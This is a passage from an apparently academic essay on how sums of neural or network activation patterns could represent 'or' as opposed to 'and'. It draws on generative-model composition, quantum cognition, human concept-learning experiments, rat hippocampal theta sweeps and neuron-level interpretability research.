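In probability codes, a pattern that is active for both "left" and "right" might mean that there is something on each side, or that there is one thing that could be on either side. In 2003, Maneesh Sahani and Peter Dayan proposed a code that distinguishes these two cases.

A network could have three units that respond to light on the left, light on the right, and light anywhere. If each unit's activity is the expected amount of light in its area, two half-bright lamps, one on each side, produce the pattern (0.5, 0.5, 1). A single full-brightness lamp that is equally likely to be on either side produces the same pattern.

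Sahani and Dayan's solution is to make each unit respond nonlinearly to every complete scene that might be present, and then to average these responses over the possible scenes. Squaring is a convenient example. Two half-bright lamps then give (0.25, 0.25, 1), because each half squared is 0.25 and the total of 1 squared is 1. A single lamp gives (1,0,1) if it is on the left and (0,1,1) if it is on the right. When the side is unknown, the average is

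½ (1,0,1) + ½ (0,1,1) = (0.5, 0.5, 1).

No definite arrangement of lamps on the two sides produces this pattern. Two lamps bright enough to give 0.5 on each side would give 2 in the third unit, and two lamps at full brightness would give (1,1,4).

This is a counterexample to vander Nat's premise that a sum never displays its components as alternatives. The pattern for "left or right" is half the sum of the patterns for "left" and "right", and it differs from every pattern for lamps on both sides. The code can use addition for "or" because it represents "and" differently. Vander Nat could reply that brains may not use such a code, and that the code relies on nonlinear units as well as on adding waves. Both points are fair, but his argument was supposed to follow from how waves add, regardless of how the neurons producing them behave.

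### Generating one thing or the other

Generative models, networks trained to produce new images or other data, provide working examples of both operations. Energy-based models assign each possible image an energy, a number that is lower for more probable images. An image's probability is proportional to the exponential of minus its energy, so adding the energies for two concepts multiplies the probabilities, which represents "both". To represent "either", a system has to add the exponentials instead. Energies therefore combine in the same way as activity in the code of Ma and colleagues.

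*Compositional Visual Generation and Inference with Energy Based Models* (2020) describes conjunction, disjunction and negation for energy-based models. The disjunction of "red" and "blue" generates objects that are either red or blue, in about equal numbers. Negation alone produced chaotic textures that lacked the unwanted concept but were useless as pictures.

Diffusion models, which many current image generators use, start from random noise and remove it in small steps. At each step the model calculates the score, a direction in which images become more probable. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) defines "and" and "not" for these models but no "or". It notes that negation can be ill-defined, since "not dark" could mean "bright" or random noise, and therefore combines negation with other concepts that keep the image realistic.

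"Or" is probably missing because scores are easier to combine for "and". A score is the slope of the logarithm of a probability, so following the sum of two models' scores leads towards images that are probable under both. Combining scores for "or" also requires the probability of the current image under each model, which a standard diffusion model doesn't provide.

A one-dimensional example shows why it matters. Suppose images are points on a line, cats cluster around −2 and ships around +2, both with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. At the point 1, the cat model's score is −3 and the ship model's is +1. Their plain average is −1, which moves the image towards 0, halfway between the clusters. But the point 1 is about 55 times as probable under the ship model. Weighting the scores by these probabilities gives

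0.018 × (−3) + 0.982 × 1 = 0.93,

which moves the image towards the ships. From the point −1, the same rule moves it towards the cats. Both rules take a weighted sum of the same two scores. The plain average leads to a compromise, and the weighting by probability leads to one alternative or the other.

*The Superposition of Diffusion Models Using the Itô Density Estimator* (2024) introduces SuperDiff, a method that estimates these probabilities during image generation. With the image generator Stable Diffusion, this takes about 209 seconds per image, compared with 1,082 seconds for a conventional estimate. For "or", SuperDiff uses the weighting in the example above. For "and", it chooses weights that keep the image equally probable under all the models. This differs from multiplying the probabilities. In the parcel example, caviar is equally probable under "food" and "expensive", but so is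 gravel, which has zero probability under both. The method therefore depends on the scores to guide it to images that have a high probability as well as an equal one under each model.

The researchers tested "or" on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained one model on five categories and another on the other five, then generated images using both models together. The usual measure of image quality, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better.

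| | Without added noise | With added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the two separate models | 13.09 | 13.50 |
| One model trained on all ten categories | 6.00 | 3.50 |
| Random choice between the two models | 4.28 | 3.99 |
| SuperDiff, best "or" setting | 4.11 | 4.00 |

SuperDiff does far better than either model alone, as expected, since each was trained on only half of the categories. Only one column shows it beating the model trained on all of them. Tossing a coin to choose which model to run works almost exactly as well as combining the two at every step. A system can therefore produce a varied set of outputs without any internal state that represents the disjunction.

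The "and" experiments used 20 pairs of concepts, such as "a sunflower" and "a lemon". A language model generated questions about each concept, and a second model answered them from the image. On the worse-represented concept of each pair, SuperDiff scored 39.9, compared with 32.5 for plain averaging of the diffusion scores and 27.6 for a single prompt such as "a sunflower that looks like a lemon". The advantage was smaller for designing molecules meant to act on two proteins at once, where the score for the weaker property averaged 0.209 ± 0.035 for SuperDiff and 0.199 for plain averaging.

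Vander Nat could accept all of this, because each finished image shows either a cat or a ship, and the alternatives appear only in the proportions of cats and ships across many images. But while an image is still mostly noise, both models can have substantial weight, so the combined state is compatible with either outcome. The extra number that "or" needs also supports a weaker version of his view, because it makes conjunction the simpler operation in systems that combine scores.

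### Regions instead of points

All these proposals treat a concept as a single pattern. A concept could instead be a region containing the patterns of everything that falls under it. Disjunction would then be the union of two regions, but some theories allow only regions of a certain shape, which the union may not have.

In 2003 Widdows and Stanley Peters proposed a disjunction to go with Widdows's method of negation. They treat "A or B" as the subspace spanned by the vectors for A and B, which contains every weighted sum of the two. This is useful for searches, because removing that subspace from a query removes two unwanted meanings at once.

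If bread, caviar, diamonds and gravel again have one unit each, "food" is the set of all patterns that use only the first two units, and "expensive" is the set of all patterns that use only the second and third. Together they span the subspace of all patterns that use only the first three units, which contains bread, caviar and diamonds but not gravel. The patterns in both "food" and "expensive" use only the second unit, which is the one for caviar. The negation of "food" contains every pattern orthogonal to it, including those for diamonds and gravel.

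De Morgan's law holds exactly for these operations. Nilsson uses it to define the intersection of two subspaces as the complement of the sum of their complements. He also shows that adding two matrices can produce the spanned subspace. In the example, the matrices for "food" and "expensive" are diagonal, with diagonals (1,1,0,0) and (0,1,1,0). Their sum has the diagonal (1,2,1,0), which is positive for exactly the items that are food or expensive. Addition therefore produces "or" when the things being added describe regions.

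The subspace for "bread or diamonds", however, contains more than the patterns for bread and the patterns for diamonds. It also includes (1,0,1,0), which lies halfway between them and is neither. This breaks a law of ordinary logic, which says that if something is C, and is also A or B, then it is either both C and A or both C and B. If C is the line through (1,0,1,0), it lies entirely within "bread or diamonds" but shares only the zero pattern with "bread" or with "diamonds". As Nilsson notes, sums of subspaces do not in general distribute over intersections.

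The excess can be serious when patterns overlap. In the earlier code, "toy" was h = f + e − g, so the subspace for "food or expensive or fragile" contains the pattern for "toy". Each independent alternative also adds a dimension, so with four units, a disjunction of four independent patterns includes every possible pattern.

In his theory of conceptual spaces, Peter Gärdenfors instead proposes that natural properties correspond to convex regions, which contain every point between any two of their points. The overlap of two convex regions is always convex, so conjunction preserves convexity, but disjunction often doesn't. For example, "below freezing or above boiling" includes −10°C and 110°C but excludes 50°C, which lies between them.

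This gives vander Nat's contrast between "and" and "or" a geometrical basis, and it fits his argument from experience. People who learn from examples have reason to expect anything between two members of a category to be a member too. But the rule is only about which properties are natural. Anyone who understands the sentence about freezing and boiling has thought of a region that breaks it, and the rules of baseball need not define strikes by a convex region.

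Nilsson also arrives at convex regions, starting from neurons that add up weighted inputs and assuming that the effective weights cannot be negative. The natural units of information are then convex cones, which are sets of patterns closed under addition and under multiplication by positive numbers. The cone for f and e contains f, e and f + e, but not f − e. Ruling out negative weights also removes the spurious "toy", because reaching h requires subtracting g.

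The same restriction prevents "or" and "not" from having their ordinary meanings. The union of the rays through f and e is not a convex cone, because it leaves out f + e. The smallest convex cone that includes both rays also contains everything between them. This is harmless for "food or expensive", since f + e is the pattern for expensive food. But the cone for jade, which is either jadeite or nephrite, would include patterns for stones halfway between the two. "Everything that is not food" can't be a convex cone either if "food" is the ray through f, because the patterns (1,0,0,0) and (0,1,0,0) both lie outside that ray but their sum is f.

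Nilsson's theory is mathematical and does not claim that all brain circuits use one code. It supports vander Nat to the extent that some disjunctions would be hard to represent exactly in populations of this kind. But the difficulty comes from the shape of the region, which affects negation as well. For any concept, including "expensive food", a region describes a whole family of activity patterns rather than a single wave, so a theory of this kind must separately explain what is active when someone thinks the concept.

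### Sums and mixtures

A sum of patterns also differs from a statistical mixture, in which the brain is in one state or the other and an observer doesn't know which. For example, one brain might always have the pattern ½(f + e) = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), while another has f half the time and e the other half. The reading for "food" is always 1 in the first brain, and either 2 or 0 in the second, with an average of 1. A researcher who averaged many recordings would find the same pattern in both, so evidence for a sum has to come from individual recordings or from a nonlinear measure. The average of the squared readings, for example, is 1 for the sum and 2 for the mixture.

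The difference is central to quantum cognition, which applies the mathematics of quantum theory to judgments and concepts. Aerts and Aerts Arguëlles (2022), in *Human Perception as a Phenomenon of Quantization*, agree with other researchers that this doesn't require quantum physics in the brain. The mathematics is appealing because it can describe judgments that break the usual rules of probability. Aerts (2007), in *Quantum Interference and Superposition in Cognition*, began with membership ratings of this kind, in which people sometimes judged that an item fitted "A or B" less well than it fitted A.

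In these models each concept is a vector of length 1, and the probability that people accept an item as a member is the squared length of the part of the vector that corresponds to the item. Aerts and Sozzo, in *Quantum Interference in Cognition*, represent "fruits or vegetables" by the sum of the vectors for "fruits" and "vegetables", divided by √2 to restore its length. Suppose an item's components in the two vectors are 0.6 and 0.4. The separate probabilities are 0.36 and 0.16, and a mixture would give their average, 0.26. The sum gives

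((0.6 + 0.4) / √2)² = 0.50.

If the second component is −0.4, the separate probabilities stay the same, but the sum gives a probability of 0.02. The difference from the average, here 0.24 in either direction, is called interference. Quantum theory uses complex numbers, which allow every value of interference between these two.

### How Aerts tells "and" from "or"

It is not obvious why such a sum should mean "or", a question Aerts (2008) raises in *Quantum Structure in Cognition*. Let μ(A) and μ(B) be the probabilities that people accept the item as a member of A and of B, respectively. Without interference, the sum gives only the average of these probabilities, whereas "or" should give μ(A) + μ(B) − μ(A)μ(B) if the two chances of membership are independent.

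He answers that people approach "Is an almond a fruit or a vegetable?" in two ways. They may treat "fruits or vegetables" as a new concept and judge directly how well the almond fits it. Or they may follow two trains of thought, asking whether it is a fruit and whether it is a vegetable, and then apply logic to the answers. The normalised sum represents the new concept, and the tensor product A ⊗ B, which keeps the two concepts apart, represents the two trains of thought. The complete state is a weighted combination of both, in what physicists call a Fock space.

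Aerts uses this same state for "A and B". The difference lies in how the two trains of thought lead to a decision. For "and", the person accepts the item if both answers are yes. For "or", the person accepts it unless both answers are no. If m² is the weight of the logical part and n² = 1 − m² is the weight of the new concept, the formulas are

μ(A and B) = m² μ(A)μ(B) + n² (average + interference)

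μ(A or B) = m² [μ(A) + μ(B) − μ(A)μ(B)] + n² (average + interference).

The last terms are identical. For an item with μ(A) = 0.8 and μ(B) = 0.4, and no interference, the results are as follows.

| | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Logical part only | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| New concept only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Equal weights | 0.46 | 0.74 |

So the sum by itself does not distinguish "and" from "or" in these models. Veloz and Desjardins (2015), in *Unitary Transformations in the Quantum Model for Conceptual Conjunctions*, describe the sum for "A and B" as a combination in which "and" plays no logical role. Aerts and Aerts Arguëlles apply the sum to "fruits or vegetables" and to "furniture and household appliances". They suggest that combining the concepts without any connective affects people's judgments more strongly than the further effect of adding "and" or "or". An olive is not a good example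 of a fruit or of a vegetable, but it seems to suit both "fruits and vegetables" and "fruits or vegetables".

The models' success in matching people's ratings is weak evidence for this account, because interference can be adjusted to fit a wide range of ratings. Aerts and Sozzo choose a separate interference angle for each of their 24 foods so that the formula reproduces the rating. A result by Veloz and Desjardins implies that, for the item above with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, a suitable angle can make the sum produce any value from about 0.25 to 0.95. That range includes both 0.32, the logical value for "and", and 0.88, the logical value for "or".

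This flexibility has limits, which is why Aerts needs the logical part. People gave "cave" a weight of 0.28 as a building, 0.95 as a dwelling and 0.28 as both. The average of the first two weights is 0.62, and interference can lower it only to about 0.43. Veloz and Desjardins object that earlier versions of the model changed a concept's vector from one item to the next, although a concept is supposed to have a single state. They keep the state fixed and vary the measurement instead.

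On Aerts's account, vander Nat is right that adding two concepts does not produce a logical "or", but it does not produce a logical "and" either. Both connectives require keeping the concepts separate and having a rule for combining two answers. The rule for "or" is De Morgan's, under which an item qualifies unless both answers are "no".

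## Experiments on "and" and "or" in people and animals

Vander Nat holds that people can combine concepts with "and" but not with "or". If he is right, the difference should affect how they learn categories, judge examples and understand sentences. Psychologists have compared the two connectives since the 1950s and have often found "or" harder. Vander Nat makes the stronger claim that no one can think a disjunctive concept at all.

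### Learning categories from examples

In *A Study of Thinking* (1956), Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin asked people to work out the rule behind a category from examples. They used 81 cards that differed in the shape, colour and number of their figures and in the number of borders. People discovered conjunctive rules, such as "red and square", more easily than disjunctive ones, such as "red or square".

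One likely reason is that learners need opposite strategies for the two kinds of rule. All members of "red and square" share both properties, so a learner can look for what the members have in common. Members of "red or square" may share neither property, as with a red circle and a green square, so the learner can infer more from non-members. If a green circle is outside the category, neither "green" nor "circle" can be one of the alternatives. A learner who looks only for common features will miss the rule, but might apply it easily once told it.

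Feldman (2000) wrote in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* that most later theories took the preference for conjunctions for granted, and that nobody had an independent explanation of it. He proposed that a concept's difficulty depends on the length of its shortest logical description, counting each mention of a feature. "Large and shaded, or large and unshaded" shortens to "large", which has length 1. "Large and shaded" and "large or shaded" both have length 2. "Large or shaded, but not both" has length 4 because each feature has to appear twice.

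Feldman tested this on 215 people with drawings of amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. For each invented species, a screen displayed all the examples and all the non-examples for 10 to 20 seconds. The participants then classified every amoeba from memory. The experiments covered 41 types of concept with three or four features. Accuracy fell as the shortest description grew longer, and people did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Length and group size together accounted for about half of the variation in performance.

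The effect of group size could explain why "or" seems harder. With two features, there are four kinds of amoeba. "Large and shaded" picks out one, while "large or shaded" picks out three and leaves out only the small unshaded kind. Both rules separate one kind from the other three, and only the labels differ. By De Morgan's law, someone who has learned "all except the small unshaded ones" has learned "large or shaded". This explanation is an inference, because Feldman did not test concepts with just two features. He also leaves open why people learn small groups more easily.

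Correct sorting doesn't prove that a participant had a single disjunctive concept, because they could have remembered the few exceptions or followed two separate habits, like Penczek's pigeon. But if Feldman is right, the extra difficulty of "or" isn't evidence that the mind can't represent alternatives. People also do learn "or" rules, though slowly, whereas the argument from waves implies that no amount of practice would help.

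### Almonds, ashtrays and toothbrushes

People already have opinions about everyday categories, so researchers can ask about "or" without teaching anyone a rule. *Disjunction of natural concepts* (Hampton, 1988) used eight pairs of categories, such as "fruits or vegetables" and "pets or farmyard animals", with 24 items for each pair. In the first experiment, 40 Stanford students rated whether each item belonged to each category separately, and a week later whether it belonged to the disjunction. Ratings ran from −3 to +3, and a positive rating meant that the item belonged.

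The students excluded from the disjunction 17 per cent of the items they had placed in exactly one of the two categories, and 5 per cent of those they had placed in both. They included 23 per cent of the items they had placed in neither. Some of these inconsistencies come from people changing their minds. Hampton calculated that if people repeated each earlier judgment half of the time and otherwise decided afresh, the figures would be 8, 1 and 27 per cent. Chance changes could explain the wrong inclusions, but not so many wrong exclusions.

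In the second experiment, different groups of students in London rated the single categories and the disjunctions, so their answers about one could not influence their answers about the other. The table lists some of the items and the percentage of students who accepted each.

| Item | First category | Second category | First "or" second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ashtray | house furnishings, 70 | furniture, 30 | 25 |
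| electric toothbrush | household appliances, 80 | kitchen utensils, 0 | 55 |
| coconut | fruits, 70 | vegetables, 0 | 100 |
| mushroom | fruits, 0 | vegetables, 50 | 90 |
| almond | fruits, 20 | vegetables, 10 | 42 |

If people applied "or" logically, the last figure would be at least as high as the larger of the other two and no higher than their sum. All five items violate this rule. But they are among the most extreme of the 192 items, and each percentage comes from only ten or twenty people, so the true violations are probably smaller. Averaged over all items, acceptance of the disjunction was only 3 percentage points below the higher of the two single figures, but it was lower in six of the eight pairs in both experiments.

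Hampton suggests that people adjust the two categories to each other. "Household appliances" on its own covers machines all over the house. Next to "kitchen utensils", it makes people think of food processors, so they no longer count the toothbrush. "Fruits or vegetables" makes them think of whatever a greengrocer sells, which includes mushrooms and almonds. Vander Nat could welcome this second explanation, because he also treats "parent" as a category whose members share something. But one participant reported being unwilling to place an item in either category alone, yet sure that "it is certainly in one or the other". The gemmologist is in the same position with her untested piece of jade.

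Hampton also used De Morgan's law to predict the ratings. Earlier experiments had shown that people's ratings for "A and B" roughly follow a formula with positive weights p, q and r. Leaving out a constant, it is

A and B = pA + qB + rAB.

On a scale from −3 to +3, "not" roughly reverses the sign of a rating. Reversing the signs of A, B and the result therefore gives the formula for "or":

A or B = −(−pA − qB + rAB) = pA + qB − rAB.

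Only the last term has changed. For "pets or farmyard animals", its weight in the first experiment was −0.212. An animal rated +2 in one category and −2 in the other has a product of −4, so this term raises its rating for "or" by about 0.85. A good fit to one category therefore partly makes up for a bad fit to the other. The predicted term appeared in four of the eight pairs in the first experiment and five in the second. In the other pairs, a weighted sum of the separate ratings, or one of them alone, was enough to predict the rating for "or".

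So people treat "or" differently from "and" in the direction that De Morgan's law predicts, but less sharply than logic requires. Aerts's models try to capture this mixture of logic and averaging. However, Hampton chose only pairs of related categories. For unrelated pairs, such as "umbrellas or theorems", he expects people to go by whichever category the item fits better. "Food or expensive" is closer to these untested pairs.

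### Mistaking "or" for "and"

"There is a fork and a knife" allows one possibility, and "There is a fork or a knife" allows three. The psychologists Vladimir Sloutsky and Yevgeniya Goldvarg argue that when a statement allows several possibilities, people tend to keep one and discard the rest. In memory experiments, people recall conjunctions more accurately than disjunctions. They often misremember "There is a star or a pencil in the box" as "There is a star and a pencil in the box".

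We would expect this error if memory kept the sum of the patterns for "star" and "pencil" but lost the connective. We would also expect it if people forgot the connective and guessed the more common one. Under either explanation, they could still have understood the "or" when they first read it.

*Children interpret disjunction as conjunction* reports that children prefer to understand "or" as "and", even in sentences with "every". They might reject "The boy is holding the banana or the apple" when he is holding only the banana. The paper explains this by a preference for readings that completely answer the question under discussion, and draws a parallel with adults. An adult who hears "You may have cake or ice cream" usually concludes that each is allowed. Adults who draw this conclusion still have the concept of "or", so the children's answers are poor evidence that children lack it.

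Formal logic has 16 possible connectives for joining two statements, because the compound can be either true or false for each of the four combinations of true and false. According to *Unsaid thoughts* (Lobina, Demestre and colleagues, 2022), languages typically have words for only two of these connectives, "and" and "or", although people seem able to think with some of the others. But these connectives join whole thoughts, and vander Nat does not object to an "or" of that kind.

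### Connectives in the brain

Brain imaging has mostly the same limitation. In *Multiple neural representations of elementary logical connectives*, Baggio, Cherubini and colleagues (2016) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Participants held in mind a sentence that combined simple propositions, such as "There is a fork or there is a knife", and then evaluated it against new facts. While they held the sentence in mind, activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, seemed to represent the sentence's surface form. When they evaluated it, the same area seemed to process its full logical meaning, and two other areas also became involved.

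In *Concept combination with logical connectives*, Baggio, Cherubini and colleagues report that one of these regions, just in front of Broca's area, was more active for "or" and "if" than for "and". They suggest that the region helps work out what a sentence implies. The difference in activity fits the idea that "or" takes more work, which is unsurprising because "A or B" is true in three cases and "A and B" in only one. It doesn't show how the brain represents the alternatives. A decoder that can tell "fork or knife" from "fork and knife" might not show this either, because it might only be detecting the different words.

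Researchers have tested whether the neural pattern for a phrase such as "young man" is the sum of the patterns for its words, and a closer test would extend these experiments to "or". It would need the patterns for "fruits", "vegetables", "fruits and vegetables", "fruits or vegetables", and the two nouns as an uncombined list. If the phrase with "or" matched the sum as well as the phrase with "and" did, the sum could not be what makes a thought conjunctive. If only the phrase with "or" matched poorly, the result would fit vander Nat's view that a sum cannot be a disjunction, but it would also suggest that "or" has some other kind of pattern. However, fMRI measures changes in blood flow, which take seconds, so a rapid alternation between two patterns could look like their sum.

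### A rat at a fork

In 1999 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed that people represent disjunction by having different things in mind at different times. In his theory, thinking about something involves partly re-creating the experience of perceiving it, which he calls simulation. Someone who thinks "food or expensive" might simulate a loaf of bread at one moment and a Rolls-Royce at the next. Dumitru and Joergensen (2018) connect such simulations to the words "and" and "or" in *Logical Connectives Modulate Attention to Simulations Evoked by the Constituents They Link*.

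The best-known recordings of neural activity alternating between two contents come from rats. The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular location. These cells also fire in rapid sequences called theta sweeps, which trace a path ahead from the rat's current location. In *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) recorded rats in a maze with several paths. The cells alternated constantly between two upcoming paths, representing one in each cycle of about 125 milliseconds.

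*Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* interprets such findings as evidence that the hippocampus represents possibilities in general, rather than just projecting the animal's experience forwards or backwards in time. The Nautilus article *In brain waves scientists see neurons juggle possible futures* reports that some cycles represented the possibility of turning back, which the rat had no obvious reason to consider. Kenneth Kay takes this as evidence that the hippocampus isn't just predicting what the animal will meet next. Robinson and Brandon (2021), in *Skipping ahead*, report that the prefrontal cortex also represents different future paths in alternate cycles.

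But the rat may not be weighing up a choice. In *Left-right-alternating theta sweeps in the entorhinal-hippocampal spatial map*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2024) describe a regular alternation between left and right in the circuit that includes the entorhinal cortex, a major source of input to the hippocampus. In *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) simulated what this input would do in a T-shaped maze. Their simulated sweeps pointed alternately 20 degrees to the left and right of the animal's heading, regardless of the walls. When they decoded the resulting place-cell activity in the usual way, it seemed to alternate between the two arms of the maze.

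Nakano and colleagues then analysed recordings from real rats. The alternation occurred at the fork, but also on the way back, when the correct route was fixed, and at corners where the rat could go only one way. They point out that the sweeps in Kay's experiment did not predict which arm the rat would choose. If the alternation is a routine scan of the surroundings, it may represent the conjunction "there is one arm on the left and another on the right".

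Sweeps can do more than scan. Mesa (2026), in *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*, describes three new studies in which sweeps turned towards whatever the rat was pursuing or attending to. In one of them, *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain’s navigation circuit*, Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues recorded rats chasing food on a string. When a rat lost track of the food, the sweeps turned towards it before the rat did. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* finds that sweeps pointed towards the goal more consistently before correct choices (24,200 sweeps) than before incorrect ones (7,938 sweeps).

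These sweeps are the most likely to be part of planning, but they point to one goal. The alternating sweeps cover two paths but look more like scanning than planning. The evidence that rats think "left or right" is therefore weaker than the first reports of alternation suggested.

### One concept or two thoughts in turn

The recordings show that a brain can keep two patterns apart by activating them at different times, whatever the rat is thinking. If a brain alternates between f and e, the patterns for "food" and "expensive", the threshold unit that computes "and" receives an input of 2 in every cycle. It never responds, because it needs an input of at least 3. With the threshold lowered to 1 for "or", it responds in every cycle. Averaging over many cycles would make the alternation look the same as a steady ½(f + e), as it does with a mixture.

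The alternation has the formula

s×f + (1 − s)×e,

where s switches between 1 and 0. Vander Nat could point out that this is still a sum at every moment. But the switch keeps the two patterns apart by multiplying them, and his own reference values also do more than add. Alternation therefore answers his claim that nature has no way to display alternatives, at least if the display may take a quarter of a second.

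He could reply that these are only two successive thoughts, since the brain represents either "food" or "expensive" at any one time. But every wave also takes time, and one cycle of an 8-hertz wave lasts 125 milliseconds. If a thought can be a wave, he needs another reason why a pattern that repeats every 250 milliseconds can't be a single thought.

A better test is whether the alternation can combine with other concepts as a unit. It can combine with "fragile", g. Adding g in every cycle gives f + g and e + g in turn, which means "fragile food, or something fragile and expensive". This is equivalent to "fragile, and either food or expensive", as it should be. But negating each pattern does not negate the alternation as a whole. It gives "not food" and "not expensive" in turn, which means "not food, or not expensive". This is true of a cheap loaf of bread, whereas "not (food or expensive)"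 is false of it, because the loaf is food.

To negate the whole disjunction, the brain would have to stop alternating and require "not food" and "not expensive" together. Some mechanism would have to track which patterns belong to the cycle and treat them as a group. The lasting state of that mechanism would be a better candidate for a disjunctive concept than the alternation itself. It would also be more practical for long lists, since cycling through ten alternatives at 125 milliseconds each takes 1.25 seconds. The recordings from rats show little evidence of such a mechanism. The alternation continues even at a corner with only one exit, so it can't depend on which options the animal has.

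## What an active neuron or feature means in an artificial network

Researchers can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a living rat, but in an artificial network they can read every activation, change any of them and run the network again. They can therefore test both when a state occurs and what effects it has, which both matter for deciding whether the state means "A and B" or "A or B". Much of the research on artificial networks assumes, as vander Nat does, that an activation pattern is the sum of the patterns for whatever is present.

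### Activations as sums of features

Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. If each feature has its own direction, and d₁, d₂ and so on are patterns of length 1 in those directions, an activation pattern is

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The number multiplying each pattern is the strength of the corresponding feature, and most of these numbers are zero at any one time. On this reading, a sum of patterns represents a conjunction. If the active features are "red", "triangle" and "large", the network represents something as red, triangular and large.

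Some concepts may not fit this scheme. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) argues that some features are not single directions. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) mention earlier work that predicts that words with a continuous attribute, such as months, which vary by season, are arranged in circles. If the months are evenly spaced around a circle, the patterns for March and May sum to a pattern that points toward April, and the patterns for January and July cancel. A decoder that interprets sums as conjunctions would misread both results.

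Even when features are directions, a read-out can detect a feature that the network doesn't have. Olah distinguishes composition, in which features combine, from superposition, in which items share neurons. He also considers a code that does neither and has a separate neuron for each coloured shape. Researchers often look for features with a linear probe, a read-out unit trained to detect a property. A probe with a weight of 1 from every neuron for a red shape would detect red perfectly, but Olah thinks that this code has no "red" feature. The probe computes the disjunction "red circle or red triangle or red square", which the researcher introduced by adding the probe.

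The choice of code also determines which disjunctions a later neuron can detect. With one neuron per coloured shape, a later neuron needs only a connection from each of two neurons to detect "black circle or white triangle". A single threshold unit can't detect this disjunction from a compositional code, which has separate neurons for colours and shapes. Whatever the unit's weights, its inputs for a black circle and a white triangle add up to the same total as its inputs for a black triangle and a white circle, because each total counts each colour and each shape once. The first two inputs therefore can't both be above the threshold while the other two are both below it.

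### A neuron with two unrelated triggers

Elhage and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic when a network packs unrelated concepts into it. Such a neuron looks disjunctive. Suppose that feature A is "cat's face" and feature B is "car window", each with the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, and that they feed two neurons:

n = A + B

m = A − B.

| What is present | n | m |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 |
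| B only | 1 | −1 |
| A and B | 2 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

Someone who records only n will see the value 1 for both cats' faces (A) and car windows (B), and will label the neuron "A or B". Someone who records both n and m can recover the features exactly, because A is (n + m)/2 and B is (n − m)/2. The disjunction is therefore a property of the single neuron, not of the pattern across both. The pattern is still not disjunctive in the many networks that replace negative activations with zero, because B alone then gives (1, 0), which differs from the other patterns.

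Two neurons can represent two features with the patterns (1,1) and (1,−1). Each neuron is polysemantic because it takes part in both patterns, but the features are not in superposition because the patterns are orthogonal. Olah describes codes like this as rotated versions of a code with one neuron per feature. A polysemantic neuron therefore does not by itself show that a network stores more features than it has neurons.

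Superposition begins if the same two neurons also represent a third feature, C. Suppose C's pattern is (2,0), the same as for A and B together. If cats' faces and car windows never occur together, (2,0) can only mean C. Olah explains superposition roughly this way, as a use of the "holes" that rare combinations leave in a code. But when a cat does sit behind a car window, the pattern means "C, or both A and B", and no decoder can tell which from these two neurons alone.

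### Formulas for neurons

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used a computer to describe neurons with logical formulas that combine concepts using AND, OR and NOT. An earlier method, Network Dissection, had labelled each neuron with the single concept that best matched its activity. Mu and Andreas studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that classifies scenes, using images in which people had marked the regions belonging to 1,105 concepts.

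"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes what each neuron in an image classifier responds to, using formulas that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For each neuron, the method marks the image regions that produced the highest 0.5 per cent of its activations, then searches for the formula that best matches these regions. The score is the area where the neuron is active and the formula applies, divided by the area where at least one of the two holds, so a perfect match scores 1. The average score was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One neuron with the single label "bullring" turned out to respond to sports fields in general, except for football fields.

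Mu and Andreas examined the formulas of 128 neurons and judged that 31 per cent of the neurons responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The other 88 neurons seemed to detect something coherent, but for 28 of these the words in the formula had no obvious connection. For example, a neuron that detects vertical rails had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Nobody had marked vertical rails in the images, so the search could only list things that have them. The "or" came from the limited vocabulary, much as vander Nat says that "mother or father" lists the parents without defining "parent".

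*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) partly solves this problem. It uses models instead of people to mark the concepts, and lets the user add a concept and repeat the search. A researcher who suspected that the neuron responds to vertical rails could add that concept and see whether the new formula scored better than the list.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, point out that making a formula longer can raise its score artificially, and that most of the formulas found by Mu and Andreas's method use OR. When they applied their own version to untrained networks, it still produced formulas like "black OR blue OR grey".

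Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose that a neuron is active over a fraction q of the image area, that a formula applies to a fraction c, and that the two are unrelated. The expected overlap is qc, so the score is about

qc / (q + c − qc).

The score grows with c, the share of the area that a formula covers. If q is 0.3, a formula covering 20 per cent of the area scores 0.14, and one covering 60 per cent scores 0.25. The search therefore favours formulas that cover a large area, such as common colours joined with OR.

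La Rosa and colleagues also divided each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and found a formula for each range. They judged that about 85 per cent of neurons responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their full range, but warn that such judgments are subjective. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels of activation. A single list joined by OR would leave out these levels, but a later neuron might be able to use them. As with the values 1 and 2 of neuron n, the strength of an activation can carry information about what is present.

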